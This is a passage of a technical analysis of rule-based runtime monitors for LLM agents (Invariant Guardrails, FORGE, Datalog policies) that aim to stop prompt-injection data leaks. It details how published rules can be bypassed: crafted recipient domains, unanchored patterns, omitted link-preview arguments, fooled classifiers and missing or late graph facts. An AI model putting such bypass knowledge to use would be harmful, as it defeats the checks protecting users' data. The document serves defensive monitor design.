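There are two possible ways around this. The `count` construct accepts a maximum, so a maximum of zero would express absence if the engine accepts one, but no documented rule uses it. Balunović and colleagues also describe predicates as functions that may operate on a trace, so a Python function that received the whole trace could search it for an approval. The rule writer would then have to program the check by hand. In FORGE, the check takes one line, `Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).`, plus rules that define `HasApproval`.

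### Before and after each tool call

The same rule can run on a stored trace or inside the agent's loop. In the loop, the surrounding program hands the monitor two lists, the past events and the pending ones:

1. The model replies with one or more proposed tool calls. The program calls `monitor.check` with the history and this reply.
2. If a rule applies, the monitor raises an exception and the tools do not run. Otherwise the program adds the reply to the history and runs them.
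3. The program calls `monitor.check` again with the tool outputs before it adds them to the history.

The check in step 3 can keep a harmful output away from the model or the user, but it comes too late to undo the call. Someone writing a rule can move it from step 1 to step 3 without noticing. One example in *Dataflow Rules* raises an error if the user writes "send", the agent then calls `send_email`, and the tool's output contains "Peter". In the sample trace, that output is "Email sent to Peter". The rule can't match without that output, so it can fire only after Peter has the email. A test on the recipient in the call's arguments would have stopped the email.

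The 2025 version of the software, Guardrails, usually runs in a separate program called Gateway, which sits between the agent and its model provider. Gateway can also sit in front of tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. According to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Guardrails*, Gateway evaluates the rules before and after every request to the model provider or a tool server. A tool call first appears in the model's reply, so Gateway can check the reply and intervene before the agent's program receives the call. Developers only have to change the address the agent sends its requests to. They can attach the rules to each request or store them for all agents that use a given Gateway.

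### Published rules that miss their target

A short rule is easy to read, but that doesn't make it right. Invariant Labs launched Guardrails with a rule meant to stop personal data from leaking to outside addresses once the agent has opened the user's inbox. It tests the recipient with this pattern:

```
.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*
```

Square brackets in a regular expression stand for a single character, and a leading `^` inside them means "none of these". The pattern therefore doesn't test whether the domain is `ourcompany.com`. It tests whether the first character after the @ sign is something other than a full stop, a dollar sign or one of the letters o, u, r, c, m, p, a, n and y. Working through some addresses by hand, and comparing the result with the lookahead pattern from the manual, gives:

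| Recipient | Launch pattern | Lookahead pattern |
|---|---|---|
| `alice@ourcompany.com` | no alarm | no alarm |
| `x@gmail.com` | alarm | alarm |
| `x@attacker.com` | no alarm | alarm |
| `x@outlook.com` | no alarm | alarm |
| `x@ourcompany.com.evil.example` | no alarm | alarm |
| `x@attacker.com, alice@ourcompany.com` | no alarm | no alarm |

An attacker can get past the launch pattern by registering a domain that starts with any of those nine letters. A developer who tested the pattern with a Gmail address and a colleague's address would see two correct results and might well deploy it. The last row shows a weakness in both patterns if the email tool accepts several addresses in one string.

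The launch rule doesn't check for personal data either, so it also blocks harmless outside email. Another rule in the same launch post has the correct lookahead. The faulty rule was still on the software's download page in May 2026 and in the launch post in August 2026.

Other examples don't check where the domain ends. The introductory rule in *Securing Agents with Rules* allows any recipient for which `match(".*@company.com", ...)` succeeds. According to the manual, `match` wraps Python's `re.match`, which doesn't require the pattern to reach the end of the text, so `x@company.com.evil.example` passes. A rule for `acme.com` in the early guide has the same flaw, although according to its comment it catches every address that doesn't end in `acme.com`.

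A plain quoted string may not always require an exact match. The early guide says that it does, and that an `r` before the quotes marks a regular expression. But one of the guide's worked examples puts a regular expression in plain quotes and still reports a violation, which could not happen if the engine compared exact values.

Some rules in the 2024 paper go wrong in their logic. One is supposed to stop an agent from sending email after it reads a document with personal data, unless the recipient owns the document. Its last condition is `output.owner == call.recipient`, which picks out precisely the email that the policy permits and lets the others through. The rule also uses two variables that it never declares, and it contains no arrow, so it says nothing about "after". A version that fits the description would be:

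```
raise "personal data emailed to someone other than the owner" if:
    (doc: ToolOutput) -> (mail: ToolCall)
    doc is tool:drive_get_files
    mail is tool:send_email
    is_pii(doc.content)
    doc.owner != mail.recipient
```

A neighboring rule is meant to forbid code that uses `pickle`, a Python library that can run hidden commands when it loads a file, after a visit to an unsafe website. But its address pattern matches `trusted.com`, so the rule would fire only after a visit to the trusted site. It may not fire even then, because the pattern starts with a caret, which ties it to the beginning of the text, and most web addresses begin with `https://`.

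The paper's main example, a rule against the Slack link previews described earlier, is sounder. It blocks any Slack message with previews enabled once the agent has read a spreadsheet or document, whatever the document contains, so an attacker can't evade it by rewording the injected instruction. But the pattern requires the argument `link_preview: true`, and according to the paper, Slack shows previews by default. If the tool follows that default, a call that omits the argument would leak data without matching the pattern.

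These mistakes are in the examples, and none of them shows a fault in the engine. But they limit what the paper's "formal guarantee" can mean in practice. The guarantee is that a permitted action violates none of the rules as written, even if a rule's condition is reversed. Testing each rule on one trace it should block and one it should allow would have exposed the two reversed rules. Testing the launch pattern requires better-chosen addresses.

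### From a workshop paper to Snyk

Invariant Labs spun off from ETH Zurich in 2024. That July, Balunović and colleagues presented their paper at an AI safety workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference. They supported the design with a few example rules and the two real products in which they had found the Slack leak, but did not run a benchmark. The company published the analyzer as open source and released Guardrails in April 2025.

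OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, built a security component on the analyzer. The component takes the agent's stream of events and an optional policy. It has two checks for web browsing. One tests whether the user's task is appropriate, and the other tests whether text the agent is about to type into a form is harmful. Both use only the most recent event, so they don't use the language's ability to connect events across a run.

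The software security company Snyk announced on June 24, 2025 that it had bought Invariant Labs, and presented Guardrails as part of what its customers would gain (Snyk, 2025). The package was still available in May 2026, at version 0.3.5. Researchers also still refer to the design. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) cites the workshop paper, and the FORGE paper includes the language in its most closely related work.

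In that comparison, from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) credit Invariant Guardrails with two of five properties, an expressive policy language and deterministic enforcement. They do not credit it with recursive queries, causal dependencies or support for multiple agents. Four other systems receive the same marks, and only FORGE, which they developed, has all five. They compared features and did not run Invariant's engine in their experiments.

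The missing marks are consistent with the 2024 definition, in which the arrow records only order and traces with several agents are left to future work. The credit for determinism is more generous, since Palumbo and colleagues define determinism as guarantees that adversarial inputs cannot bypass. A rule that tests tool names and order fits this definition, but many of Invariant's published rules also call a classifier, and an attacker who fools the classifier gets past the rule. FORGE policies can call classifiers too, so the two systems differ less on determinism than the rest of the table might suggest.

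## What recursion and joins over trace positions can express

Palumbo and colleagues criticize Invariant's language for lacking recursion, but many useful policies don't need it. How much recursion adds depends on the policy and on how the encoder represents dependencies. The table below pairs each kind of rule with a policy that the kinds above it cannot express. A check on the candidate action alone cannot express even the first policy.

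| Kind of rule | Policy that needs it |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of variables, equal values, order comparisons | No email to an outsider after the agent has read the inbox |
| The same, plus negation | No email to an outsider if the last file the agent read was protected |
| Recursive relations with one column | No email to an outsider that depends on untrusted text, through however many agents |
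| Recursive relations with two or more columns | Transactions close in the reverse of the order in which they opened, in a log that gives them no identifiers |

### A fixed number of events

The inbox policy takes one rule with two events and a comparison of their positions:

```
violation(M) :-
    call(R, read_inbox), event(R, S, P),
    call(M, send_email), event(M, S, Q), P < Q,
    recipient(M, A), external(A).
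```

A join on the recipient catches an agent that emails the same person twice in a session:

```
violation(M) :-
    call(L, send_email), recipient(L, A), event(L, S, P),
    call(M, send_email), recipient(M, A), event(M, S, Q), P < Q.
```

The variable A can stand for any address, including one the policy author has never seen. Such a rule can also require three payments by naming three events in increasing order, but the author must fix that number when writing the rule.

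The policy about the last file read needs negation, because "last" means that no other read came in between:

```
read_between(R, M) :-
    call(R, read_file),  event(R, S, P),
    call(X, read_file),  event(X, S, N),
    call(M, send_email), event(M, S, Q), P < N, N < Q.
last_read(R, M) :-
    call(R, read_file),  event(R, S, P),
    call(M, send_email), event(M, S, Q), P < Q,
    not read_between(R, M).
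```

A rule without negation cannot do this, because it would keep all its matches if a harmless read were inserted between the protected read and the email. The same limitation applies to the missing approval in Invariant's language.

Datalog rules with negation but no recursion can express exactly the same queries as first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists" over single elements. *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming* (Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, 2001) gives this equivalence. If the rules are also safe, this form of Datalog matches the core of SQL without grouping and totals.

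### Influence through a chain of unknown length

FORGE calls the two recursive relations of the running example `Tainted` and `HasSecret`. On its denser graph, they lead to a verdict in three rounds instead of five:

| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | `Tainted(e3)`, `HasSecret(e5)` |
| 2 | `Tainted(e4)`, `Tainted(e6)`, `HasSecret(e6)` |
| 3 | `Tainted(e5)`, `Deny(e6)` |
| 4 | none |

Without recursion, an author would need separate rules for one edge, two edges and so on, and no finite set of these rules would be right about every run. Suppose the longest rule has k `edge` conditions and no rule uses negation. Consider a run in which an untrusted document influences an email only along a single chain of k + 1 edges. If no rule fires, the policy misses the leak. If a rule does fire, it has matched at most k edges, so at least one edge in the chain played no part in the match. In a second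 run that lacks only that edge, the rule still fires because all the facts it matched are still there, but the email no longer depends on the document, so the policy reports a leak that did not happen.

Negation lets a first-order rule test whether an edge is missing, but only near the events the rule already matches. Suppose that in one run, a long relay of messages between agents carries an untrusted document to an outside email, and a second long relay carries a public document to an internal note. In another run, the relays swap halfway, so the untrusted document ends up in the note. The two runs look the same around any single event, and first-order rules over the edges can test only such neighborhoods, so they cannot distinguish the runs. *Advances in Algorithmic Meta Theorems* (2024) gives graph connectivity as the standard example of a property these rules cannot express. The general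 result, as Gurevich (2023) recounts in *The umbilical cord of finite model theory*, is that no first-order query returns all the pairs connected by a path in an arbitrary relation. This result goes back to work by Ronald Fagin in the 1970s.

### When recursion adds nothing

Applying "may have influenced" recursively adds no new pairs if the relation means "came earlier in the log", as it does for Invariant's arrow. If P is before Q and Q is before R, then P is before R, so the relation already contains that pair.

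More surprisingly, the same is true of FORGE's graph as long as one agent works in one conversation and the model receives the full history each time. Any path from an untrusted document to a later tool call then runs through events in that call's own history. The document is in the history too, so FORGE also draws an edge from it straight to the call. One join finds it:

```
tainted_call(Y) :- call(Y, T), edge(X, Y), untrusted(X).
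```

A rule with no recursion would block the leaking email in Palumbo and colleagues' seven-event example, although they write that identifying the leak requires transitive reasoning. The facts they list include `DependsOn(v6, v3)` and `DependsOn(v6, v5)`, which link the email directly to the vendor document and to the sensitive file.

Recursion starts to matter when agents have separate contexts, because a message between agents has only one direct dependency and the receiving agent never sees the sender's history. If a first agent reads the document and a third agent sends the email, the path is:

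document → first agent's reply → message → second agent's reply → message → third agent's reply

Each handover adds two edges, so after h handovers the document is 2h + 1 edges away. A fixed-length rule would work only if its author knew the largest possible h. In the OpenClaw deployment that Palumbo and colleagues built, the personal and project agents may query each other, so the list of permitted queries does not limit the number of handovers.

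A single agent can produce long paths too. If the surrounding program replaces old messages with a summary to save space, later replies depend on the summary instead of the document, and each new summary adds a step to the path.

Separate contexts also make a finer policy possible. Suppose untrusted text may influence an outside email only after a redaction tool has processed it:

```
raw(X) :- untrusted(X).
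raw(Y) :- edge(X, Y), raw(X), not redacted(Y).
```

Here `redacted(Y)` means Y is an output of the redaction tool, and the policy forbids outside emails that are `raw`. In a single conversation, these rules block every later outside email because the direct edge from the document to the reply bypasses the tool. The rules become useful if the program passes the tool's output directly to a second agent that never received the document. A rule that only compared positions could not distinguish the two setups.

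### Counting in twos

Recursion can also run along the trace itself. Suppose a bookkeeping agent records every transfer as two payments, one out of an account and one into another, so a finished session should contain an even number of payments. Let `next(E, F)` mean that F is the event directly after E. The rules below derive `even(E)` if the number of payments up to and including E is even, and `odd(E)` if it is odd:

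```
odd(E)  :- first(E), payment(E).
even(E) :- first(E), not payment(E).
even(F) :- next(E, F), odd(E),  payment(F).
odd(F)  :- next(E, F), even(E), payment(F).
even(F) :- next(E, F), even(E), not payment(F).
odd(F)  :- next(E, F), odd(E),  not payment(F).
```

If the agent pays, reads a file, then pays twice more, the number of payments after each event is odd, odd, even and odd. The session is in breach if the number is odd after the last event.

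First-order rules cannot test whether the number of payments is even, because they refer to only a fixed number of events at a time. With each new variable, a rule can pick an event in a stretch of the trace and then examine the part before or after it, which at best halves the stretch. A policy that nests k variables and compares positions only by order therefore cannot distinguish 2^k payments in a row from 2^k + 1, even though one number is even and the other is odd. First-order rules can check for a number fixed in advance, such as "at least five payments", but they have no general way to compare quantities.

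Even with positions, non-recursive rules cannot define reachability. If each payment has an edge to the second payment after it, the last payment is reachable from the first exactly when the number of payments is odd. If non-recursive rules could define reachability, they could therefore also define parity, which is impossible.

The relations `even`, `odd` and `tainted` have one column each. Gottlob and Koch studied recursion through one-column relations in *Monadic Datalog and the Expressive Power of Languages for Web Information Extraction*. They wanted a language for picking items out of web pages, which they treated as trees, and their worked example is also a parity test. They proved that on trees, rules with this kind of recursion have the power of monadic second-order logic, which extends first-order logic with variables for sets of elements.

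A trace in a single order is a sequence, which is a tree without branches. By the Büchi-Elgot-Trakhtenbrot theorem, monadic second-order logic and finite-state machines define the same sets of sequences, called regular languages. A finite-state machine reads a sequence once and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. In the parity example, `even` and `odd` are the two states and each rule is a transition. Someone who can draw a policy as a state diagram, such as one requiring a purchase to go through quote, approval and payment, can copy it into one-column rules almost mechanically.

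The match with finite-state machines holds only if rules look at a fixed number of event labels, such as "payment" or "call to `send_email`", and never compare values. The rule against emailing the same person twice uses no recursion, but no finite-state machine can enforce it for an unlimited number of addresses, because the machine would have to store every address used so far. Joins on values and recursion along positions therefore add different kinds of expressive power, and a language can have either without the other.

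The expressive power of one-column rules also depends on small details of the encoding. *A note on monadic datalog on unranked trees* (2013) notes that these rules can express less if the database omits the facts marking the root, the leaves or the last child of each node. In a trace, the corresponding facts mark the first and last events. A rule without negation cannot establish that nothing follows an event, so it helps if the encoder stores these facts. During a live run the last event keeps changing, so a verdict based on it may change too.

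### Nested transactions

Suppose an agent can open transactions inside one another to any depth, in the same database or different ones, and a policy requires it to close them in reverse order. If the log gives each transaction its own identifier, a rule can check the policy using negation without recursion, by looking for a transaction that closes while one opened after it is still open. If the log records only which database each opening and closing belongs to, a finite-state machine cannot check the policy at unlimited depth, even when there is only one database. A machine with k states must be in the same state after two different numbers of openings between 0 and k. It treats the two cases alike from then on, although they require different numbers of closings.

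Relations over a trace can use two columns to locate each event by the gaps before and after it. Gaps are numbered in order, with gap 0 before the first event and gap 1 after it. `opens(P, Q, D)` means that the event between gaps P and Q opens a transaction in database D, `closes(P, Q, D)` means that the event closes one, and `other(P, Q)` covers every other event.

```
balanced(P, P) :- gap(P).
balanced(P, Q) :- other(P, Q).
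balanced(P, S) :- opens(P, Q, D), balanced(Q, R), closes(R, S, D).
balanced(P, R) :- balanced(P, Q), balanced(Q, R).
```

If the agent opens a transaction in database A, opens another in database B, and closes the one in B before the one in A, the engine derives `balanced(2, 2)` for the empty stretch in the middle, then `balanced(1, 3)` for the transaction in B, and finally `balanced(0, 4)` for the whole trace. If the agent closes the one in A first, the engine never derives `balanced(0, 4)`, because D appears in both `opens` and `closes`, so the two must name the same database. Without that join, the rules would only check that openings and closings balance, and the second trace would pass.

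An encoder can make policies easier to write by storing each transaction as a tree node, with its contents as children. Rules about what happens inside a transaction then need only one-column relations. But a tree can't represent overlapping transactions, so the encoder would have to detect and report them.

### Everything that a polynomial-time program can check

On ordered databases, stratified Datalog expresses exactly the properties that a polynomial-time program can check. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of its input size n, such as n² or n³. Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi each presented a version of this theorem for first-order logic with a fixed-point operator at a conference in 1982, and Christos Papadimitriou published one for Datalog in 1985.

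A database is "ordered" if it contains a first value, a last value and a successor relation that runs through all its values. A trace almost has such a relation. *The Expressive Power of Higher-Order Datalog* (Charalambidis, Nomikos and Rondogiannis, 2019) gives a detailed proof for sequences stored in facts such as `input 0 a 1`, which puts the symbol `a` between positions 0 and 1. The gaps in the transaction example have the same layout.

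One half of the theorem is that evaluating a fixed set of rules takes at most polynomial time. The proof refines the argument that evaluation always ends. If the database has n values, a relation with t columns has at most n^t rows. This limits the number of rounds, and each round takes polynomial time.

The other half is that rules can imitate any polynomial-time program. The proof represents the program as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and builds rules that derive the machine's whole history:

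1. Tuples of positions number the steps. In a trace with positions 0 to 99, the pair (3, 27) stands for step 327, so pairs cover 10,000 steps and triples a million.
2. Derived relations hold the symbol in each tape cell, the machine's state and the place of its reading head, all at each step.
3. One group of rules copies the trace onto the tape at step 0. Another applies the machine's instructions, and a third carries unchanged cells over to the next step.
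4. A last rule derives `accept` if the machine reaches its accepting state.

A policy written like this would be hard to maintain, and polynomial time can still be far too slow for a check before every tool call. But the theorem is useful when a policy seems impossible to write. If a polynomial-time program could check the policy from the recorded facts, some set of stratified rules can too, provided the values have an order.

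### Putting values in order

Positions order the events, but a trace database also contains addresses, file paths and account numbers. An author can order those by first appearance. With `occurs(V, P, K)` meaning that value V appears at position P under argument K:

```
seen_before(V, P)   :- occurs(V, P, K), occurs(V, Q, L), Q < P.
first_seen(V, P)    :- occurs(V, P, K), not seen_before(V, P).
value_before(V, W)  :- first_seen(V, P), first_seen(W, Q), P < Q.
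```

In the running example, `vendor.txt` comes before `merger.txt`, which comes before `audit@xyz.example`. The body of the email first appears in the same event as that address, so the order needs a tiebreaker, such as a fixed ranking of argument names. If one argument holds a list, the encoder must also record each item's place in it. Any such definition will do, because *Pseudorandom Finite Models* (2023) notes that the theorem applies as soon as we have defined a total order over the elements "somehow".

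Queries that rely on order can also give inconsistent results. Gurevich points out that the order in which a database stores its rows in memory is accidental and varies between machines, so a query for "the first row" has no fixed meaning. The same problem arises when two agents work in parallel, because the recorder may write their events in either order. A policy that depends on that order could block a run on one machine and allow it on another. A parity test on the number of payments is safe because the order doesn't affect the count.

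FORGE's dependency graph leaves concurrent events unordered. If the rules can use only that graph, the theorem does not apply. Dantsin and colleagues prove that rules without an order cannot test whether the database has an even number of elements. When elements are interchangeable, any rule that derives a fact about one derives it about all, so the rules cannot pick out one element to start counting from. Gurevich conjectured that no reasonable logic captures polynomial time on unordered structures, and the conjecture was still open in 2023.

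Data from outside the trace may also lack an order. Suppose a large purchase needs approval from a majority of a committee whose members are listed in the company directory. Members who have approved it appear in the trace, but the others may not, so first appearance cannot order the whole committee. Without an order, stratified rules cannot compare the sizes of the two groups for a committee of arbitrary size. The simplest fix is to number the directory's rows, though an engine with built-in counting would not need this. Following a reporting line from an employee up to a director needs no order because it is only reachability.

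### New numbers, other runs and the meaning of text

In the theorem, a value such as 200 is just a name. Rules can check whether a single payment exceeds a limit of 500 if they are given a way to compare numbers. But if an agent makes three payments of 200, the total of 600 may not appear in the database, and plain rules cannot create it. Gurevich gives the similar example of an average salary that no employee earns.

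According to Dantsin and colleagues, comparing integers by size does not raise the worst-case complexity of Datalog, but letting recursive rules add one to a number makes the language undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every query. To avoid this problem, Kaminski, Kostylev and colleagues restrict how rules may use numbers in *The Complexity and Expressive Power of Limit Datalog*. FORGE's engine instead offers a built-in sum, which one of its coding policies uses to block further edits once more than 1,000 lines of changes await a security scan.

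Some security properties compare runs that did not both happen. An example is whether the agent would have sent the same email if the vendor document had been harmless, when the database holds only the run in which it was harmful. Taint rules check the easier question of whether the document could have influenced the email, so they flag some emails that would have been identical anyway. Storing both runs would not settle the original question, because a model may word the same email differently each time. Another such property, which Palumbo and colleagues state for OpenClaw, is that an agent's stored files are the same whether or not another agent has queried it. They achieve this by keeping exchanges with other agents out of the agent's memory, not with a Datalog rule.

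The rules also treat a message as a single value. They can compare it with another value or, with a helper function, search it for a word. If a manager asks whether Alex is free on Tuesday and the answer mentions a clinic, joins over events cannot detect that the answer discloses something about Alex's health. Palumbo and colleagues accept that their structural rules cannot express policies about content, and they pass such questions to a language model.

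## Negation on an unfinished run

Negation as failure is riskier during a run than afterwards, because a fact that the engine cannot derive now may become derivable after a later event. Palumbo and colleagues give FORGE's policies the usual closed-world reading, which assumes that the database contains every relevant fact. A monitor that checks each tool call applies this assumption at every check, while the trace is still growing.

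Rules without negation don't have this problem because they are monotone, meaning new facts can add conclusions but never remove any. Once such a rule derives `violation(e6)`, that conclusion stays true whatever events follow. Later events can invalidate a conclusion from a rule with `not`, depending on which part of the trace the negated condition covers.

### Two policies, event by event

One policy forbids sending an email without an earlier approval. Another forbids making a payment that never gets a receipt. Let `approves(X, Y)` mean that event X approves event Y, and `receipt(X, Y)` that event X files a receipt for payment Y:

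```
approved(Y)    :- approves(X, Y), event(X, S, P), event(Y, S, Q), P < Q.
unapproved(Y)  :- call(Y, send_email), not approved(Y).

receipted(Y)   :- receipt(X, Y), event(Y, S, P), event(X, S, Q), P < Q.
unreceipted(Y) :- call(Y, pay_invoice), not receipted(Y).
```

Suppose the monitor only logs its verdicts, so the email in e6 goes out and the running example continues for five more events:

| Latest event | `unapproved` | `unreceipted` |
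|---|---|---|
| e5: output with the internal file | none | none |
| e6: call to `send_email` | e6 | none |
| e7: output of e6 | e6 | none |
| e8: user message approving e6 | e6 | none |
| e9: call to `pay_invoice` | e6 | e9 |
| e10: output of e9 | e6 | e9 |
| e11: call that files a receipt for e9 | e6 | none |

The approval in e8 comes too late to clear e6. The verdict on e9 appears with the payment and disappears two events later, so an engine that stores its conclusions between events has to retract it. No payment has a receipt when the agent proposes it, so a monitor that blocked on `unreceipted` would block every payment. The same query works well on the stored trace of a finished run.

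The comparison `P < Q` in the first rule is easy to leave out. Without it, the approval in e8 would count, and `unapproved(e6)` would disappear too. A live monitor would block the email, but an auditor running the same rules over the finished trace would find nothing wrong.

### A test for stable verdicts

Once the engine has derived a violation, it remains derivable for the rest of the run if two conditions hold:

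1. The trace grows only at the end. Recorded facts never change, and every new fact concerns at least one event later than all those recorded so far.
2. The rule's positive conditions fix a position in the trace. Every negated condition, with everything the engine could use to derive it, concerns only positions up to that one.

For example, `unapproved(e6)` still holds as the run continues. The positive fact it depends on, `call(e6, send_email)`, stays in the database, so the violation could disappear only if the engine later derived `approved(e6)`. That would require a new fact, but new facts concern positions after 6, and the rule for `approved` accepts only approvals from before the email. If the negated relation itself uses negation, the same argument applies one level at a time. The stored facts up to position 6 don't change, so the first level of derived relations doesn't change for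 those positions, and the same is true of each level above it.

If the positive conditions also stay within the fixed position, a violation cannot appear late either, and the monitor needs to check each event only once. A blocked agent can still get approval and try again, because the second attempt is a new event with its own verdict.

The rule for the last file read before an email passes the test because it negates only reads that came before that email. A rule about the last event of the trace fails because `last(e6)` stops being true when e7 arrives. The rule `external(V) :- recipient(E, V), not internal(V)` depends on a list outside the trace. If an administrator adds an address to the organization's list during a session, that address stops being external, and the violation from an earlier email to it disappears. The monitor could keep the list fixed for each session or record each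 change as an event.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses a similar restriction to prove its system, Agent-C, correct. Agent-C stores a call and its output as one event, and adds the output after the monitor has checked that event. Its specifications may refer only to outputs from earlier steps, so adding the new output cannot make a compliant trace violate them.

In a dependency graph, the history of the candidate action replaces "positions up to that one". This history is complete when the agent proposes the action, so FORGE's condition `not HasApproval(a)` is stable if the rules for `HasApproval` search only the history of `a`.

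### Bad prefixes and a third verdict

Researchers in runtime verification, which checks running systems against formal specifications, have studied the same distinction. A bad prefix is an initial sequence of events that no continuation can make acceptable. A safety property is a requirement for which every violating run has a bad prefix. Events e0 to e6 form a bad prefix for the approval policy. The receipt policy has no bad prefixes, because a receipt may still follow any payment.

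In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) define three verdicts for requirements in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events in an infinite run. The verdict is true if every continuation of the events so far meets the requirement, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. Their example forbids a bad event before a program calls its initialization function. The verdict is inconclusive until one of the two happens, then permanently false if the bad event came first or permanently true if the call did. Bauer and colleagues argue that forcing a choice between true and false while the verdict is inconclusive would mislead.

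By this standard, the verdict on the approval policy is inconclusive up to e5 and false from e6 on. It can never become true, because the agent could always send another unapproved email. The verdict on the receipt policy is inconclusive throughout. A Datalog engine has only two outcomes, derived and not derived, so `unreceipted(e9)` looks just as final as `unapproved(e6)`. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends the three verdicts to concurrent systems.

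In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) consider the standard requirement that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement. Any finite beginning of a run could continue with only acknowledgements, which would meet the requirement, or only requests, which would break it. The verdict is therefore always inconclusive, and they conclude that "no run-time monitor will ever be useful for this property".

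### Repairing "must happen later"

Their conclusion is about runs that never end. Agent sessions usually do end, so a monitor can wait for the session to close and then report every payment without a receipt. This works only if closing is final. Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, compares declaring an input complete to closing the polls in an election, an irrevocable decision that rules out any result that depends on a late ballot. If a user reopens the session the next morning and files the receipt, the monitor will already have reported the payment as a violation.

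A deadline gives an earlier answer. These rules require a receipt within five events of the payment:

```
receipted_by(Y, D) :- receipt(X, Y), event(X, S, Q), event(N, S, D), Q <= D.
overdue(Y)         :- call(Y, pay_invoice), event(Y, S, P),
                      event(N, S, D), D = P + 5, not receipted_by(Y, D).
```

The payment is at position 9, so the engine can first apply the second rule to it at position 14. The receipt in e11 meets the deadline. Without it, the engine would derive `overdue(e9)` when e14 arrived, and a receipt in e15 would not change that. Policies with a deadline pass the stability test because the deadline fixes a position. But the rule never fires if the run stops producing events before e14. A deadline in minutes has a similar problem, so the monitor needs a timer that adds an event when the time is up.

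A deadline reveals a missing receipt only after the money has gone. To prevent the problem from growing, the author can make the next payment depend on the receipt for the previous one:

```
deny(Z) :- candidate(Z), call(Z, pay_invoice), event(Z, S, R),
           call(Y, pay_invoice), output(O, Y), event(Y, S, P), P < R,
           not receipted_by(Y, R).
```

The condition `output(O, Y)` restricts the rule to payments the program carried out. Without it, a blocked payment, which never gets a receipt, would block all later ones. FORGE has a policy of the same form, which stops further edits while too many changed lines await a security scan.

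Such a rewrite always leaves something out. Amjad and colleagues re-prove a theorem by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider that every requirement combines a safety property with a liveness property, which no finite prefix can refute. For example, suppose each payment must get a receipt before the next payment. A monitor can enforce the safety part by blocking a payment until the previous one has its receipt, but it cannot ensure that the last receipt ever arrives.

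### Blocking on part of the graph, permitting on all of it

When agents run on several machines, each monitor may hold only part of the dependency graph. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) compares two tasks on graphs split across machines. The first is finding deadlocks, in which database transactions wait for each other in a cycle. Once two machines have pooled enough edges to find a cycle, no edge from a third machine can undo it. The second is finding garbage, objects in memory that the running program can no longer reach. A machine that finds no path to an object can't safely delete it, because another machine may hold the missing edge.

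The general rule is the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"): a program has a consistent distributed implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotone. An implementation is consistent if its outcome doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive. Coordination means messages that the machines would have to exchange even if one of them held all the data, to confirm that nothing is missing. Hellerstein proposed the theorem as a conjecture in 2010. *Relational transducers for declarative networking* (2010) proved a version for networks of machines that run database queries on their own data and on incoming messages. Hellerstein now points out that people have applied the theorem far more broadly than that proof allowed, and he extends it to any function between ordered inputs and outputs.

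Taint is like deadlock in that it requires only that a path exists. A monitor with part of the graph can block an email as soon as it finds a path from untrusted text, but it can't permit the email until it establishes that no such path exists anywhere. The rule that permits an action, `permitted(A) :- candidate(A), not violation(A)`, contains a negation, so even a policy whose own rules never use `not` needs the complete history before an action can go ahead.

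The theorem doesn't rule out all negation. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) shows that some non-monotone queries need no coordination if machines may conclude that certain facts don't exist. Hellerstein and Alvaro give the practical example of an online shop whose checkout request lists all earlier changes to the cart. A server that receives the request waits until it has processed every change on the list, so it doesn't have to ask the other servers whether there are more.

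### An approval that is still on its way

FORGE uses a similar method for events that have happened but have not yet reached the monitor. Suppose a manager approves an email, and the agent receives the approval and proposes the email, but the monitor's copy of the graph doesn't contain the approval yet. The condition `not approved(e6)` then holds, so the monitor blocks an email that complied with the policy. If the late fact were an untrusted document, the monitor would let a tainted email through.

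FORGE prevents this in four steps:

1. The service that records events gives each update to the graph a sequence number, and the numbers only increase.
2. It streams the updates to a pool of workers. Each worker keeps its own copy of the graph and evaluates the policy.
3. The query about a candidate action carries the number by which the service had registered the action's whole history.
4. A worker whose copy has not reached that number waits before it gives a verdict.

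If an action's history was complete at update 41 and a worker has loaded 38 updates, the worker waits for three more. This ensures only that the worker has that action's history. Its copy may still lack an approval that a manager entered in another system and that never reached the agent, so a rule that searched the whole session for approvals could give different answers on different workers.

The approach also assumes that the service registers a method's events before any other step can use them. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when one method starts several concurrent tasks and FORGE has no checkpoint inside that method. Suppose one task fetches a web page and passes the text to a second agent, which proposes an email before the first method finishes. If the graph does not yet contain the web page, the monitor will find no taint.

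Waiting also doesn't help if a message never arrives. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, point out that the three verdicts of Bauer and colleagues assume a monitor that has a complete record of events so far. Their monitor starts with the entire timeline marked as unknown. Each timestamped message fills in one point, and the monitor closes the gap between two points only when it can establish that nothing else happened there. A condition that depends on a gap is unknown, but "unknown and false" is still false, so the monitor can often reach a verdict before every gap closes, and closing the remaining gaps never overturns that verdict.

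With this approach, `approved(e6)` would be unknown instead of false if the approval might be missing. The agent's program would still have to send the email, block it or wait.

### Missing facts and default decisions

In FORGE, a deny rule overrides any allow rule. If neither kind matches, a default set for the deployment decides, so whether an action needs an allow rule at all is a matter of configuration. The effect of a missing fact depends on where in the policy it was needed:

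| Rule | Missing fact | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a).` | an edge from the untrusted text | no denial, so a leak may go through |
| `Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).` | the approval | FORGE blocks an approved call |
| `Allow(a) :- HasApproval(a).` | the approval | the default decides, if no other rule applies |
| `Allow(a) :- HasApproval(a), not Revoked(a).` | the withdrawal of the approval | FORGE allows a call that is no longer approved |

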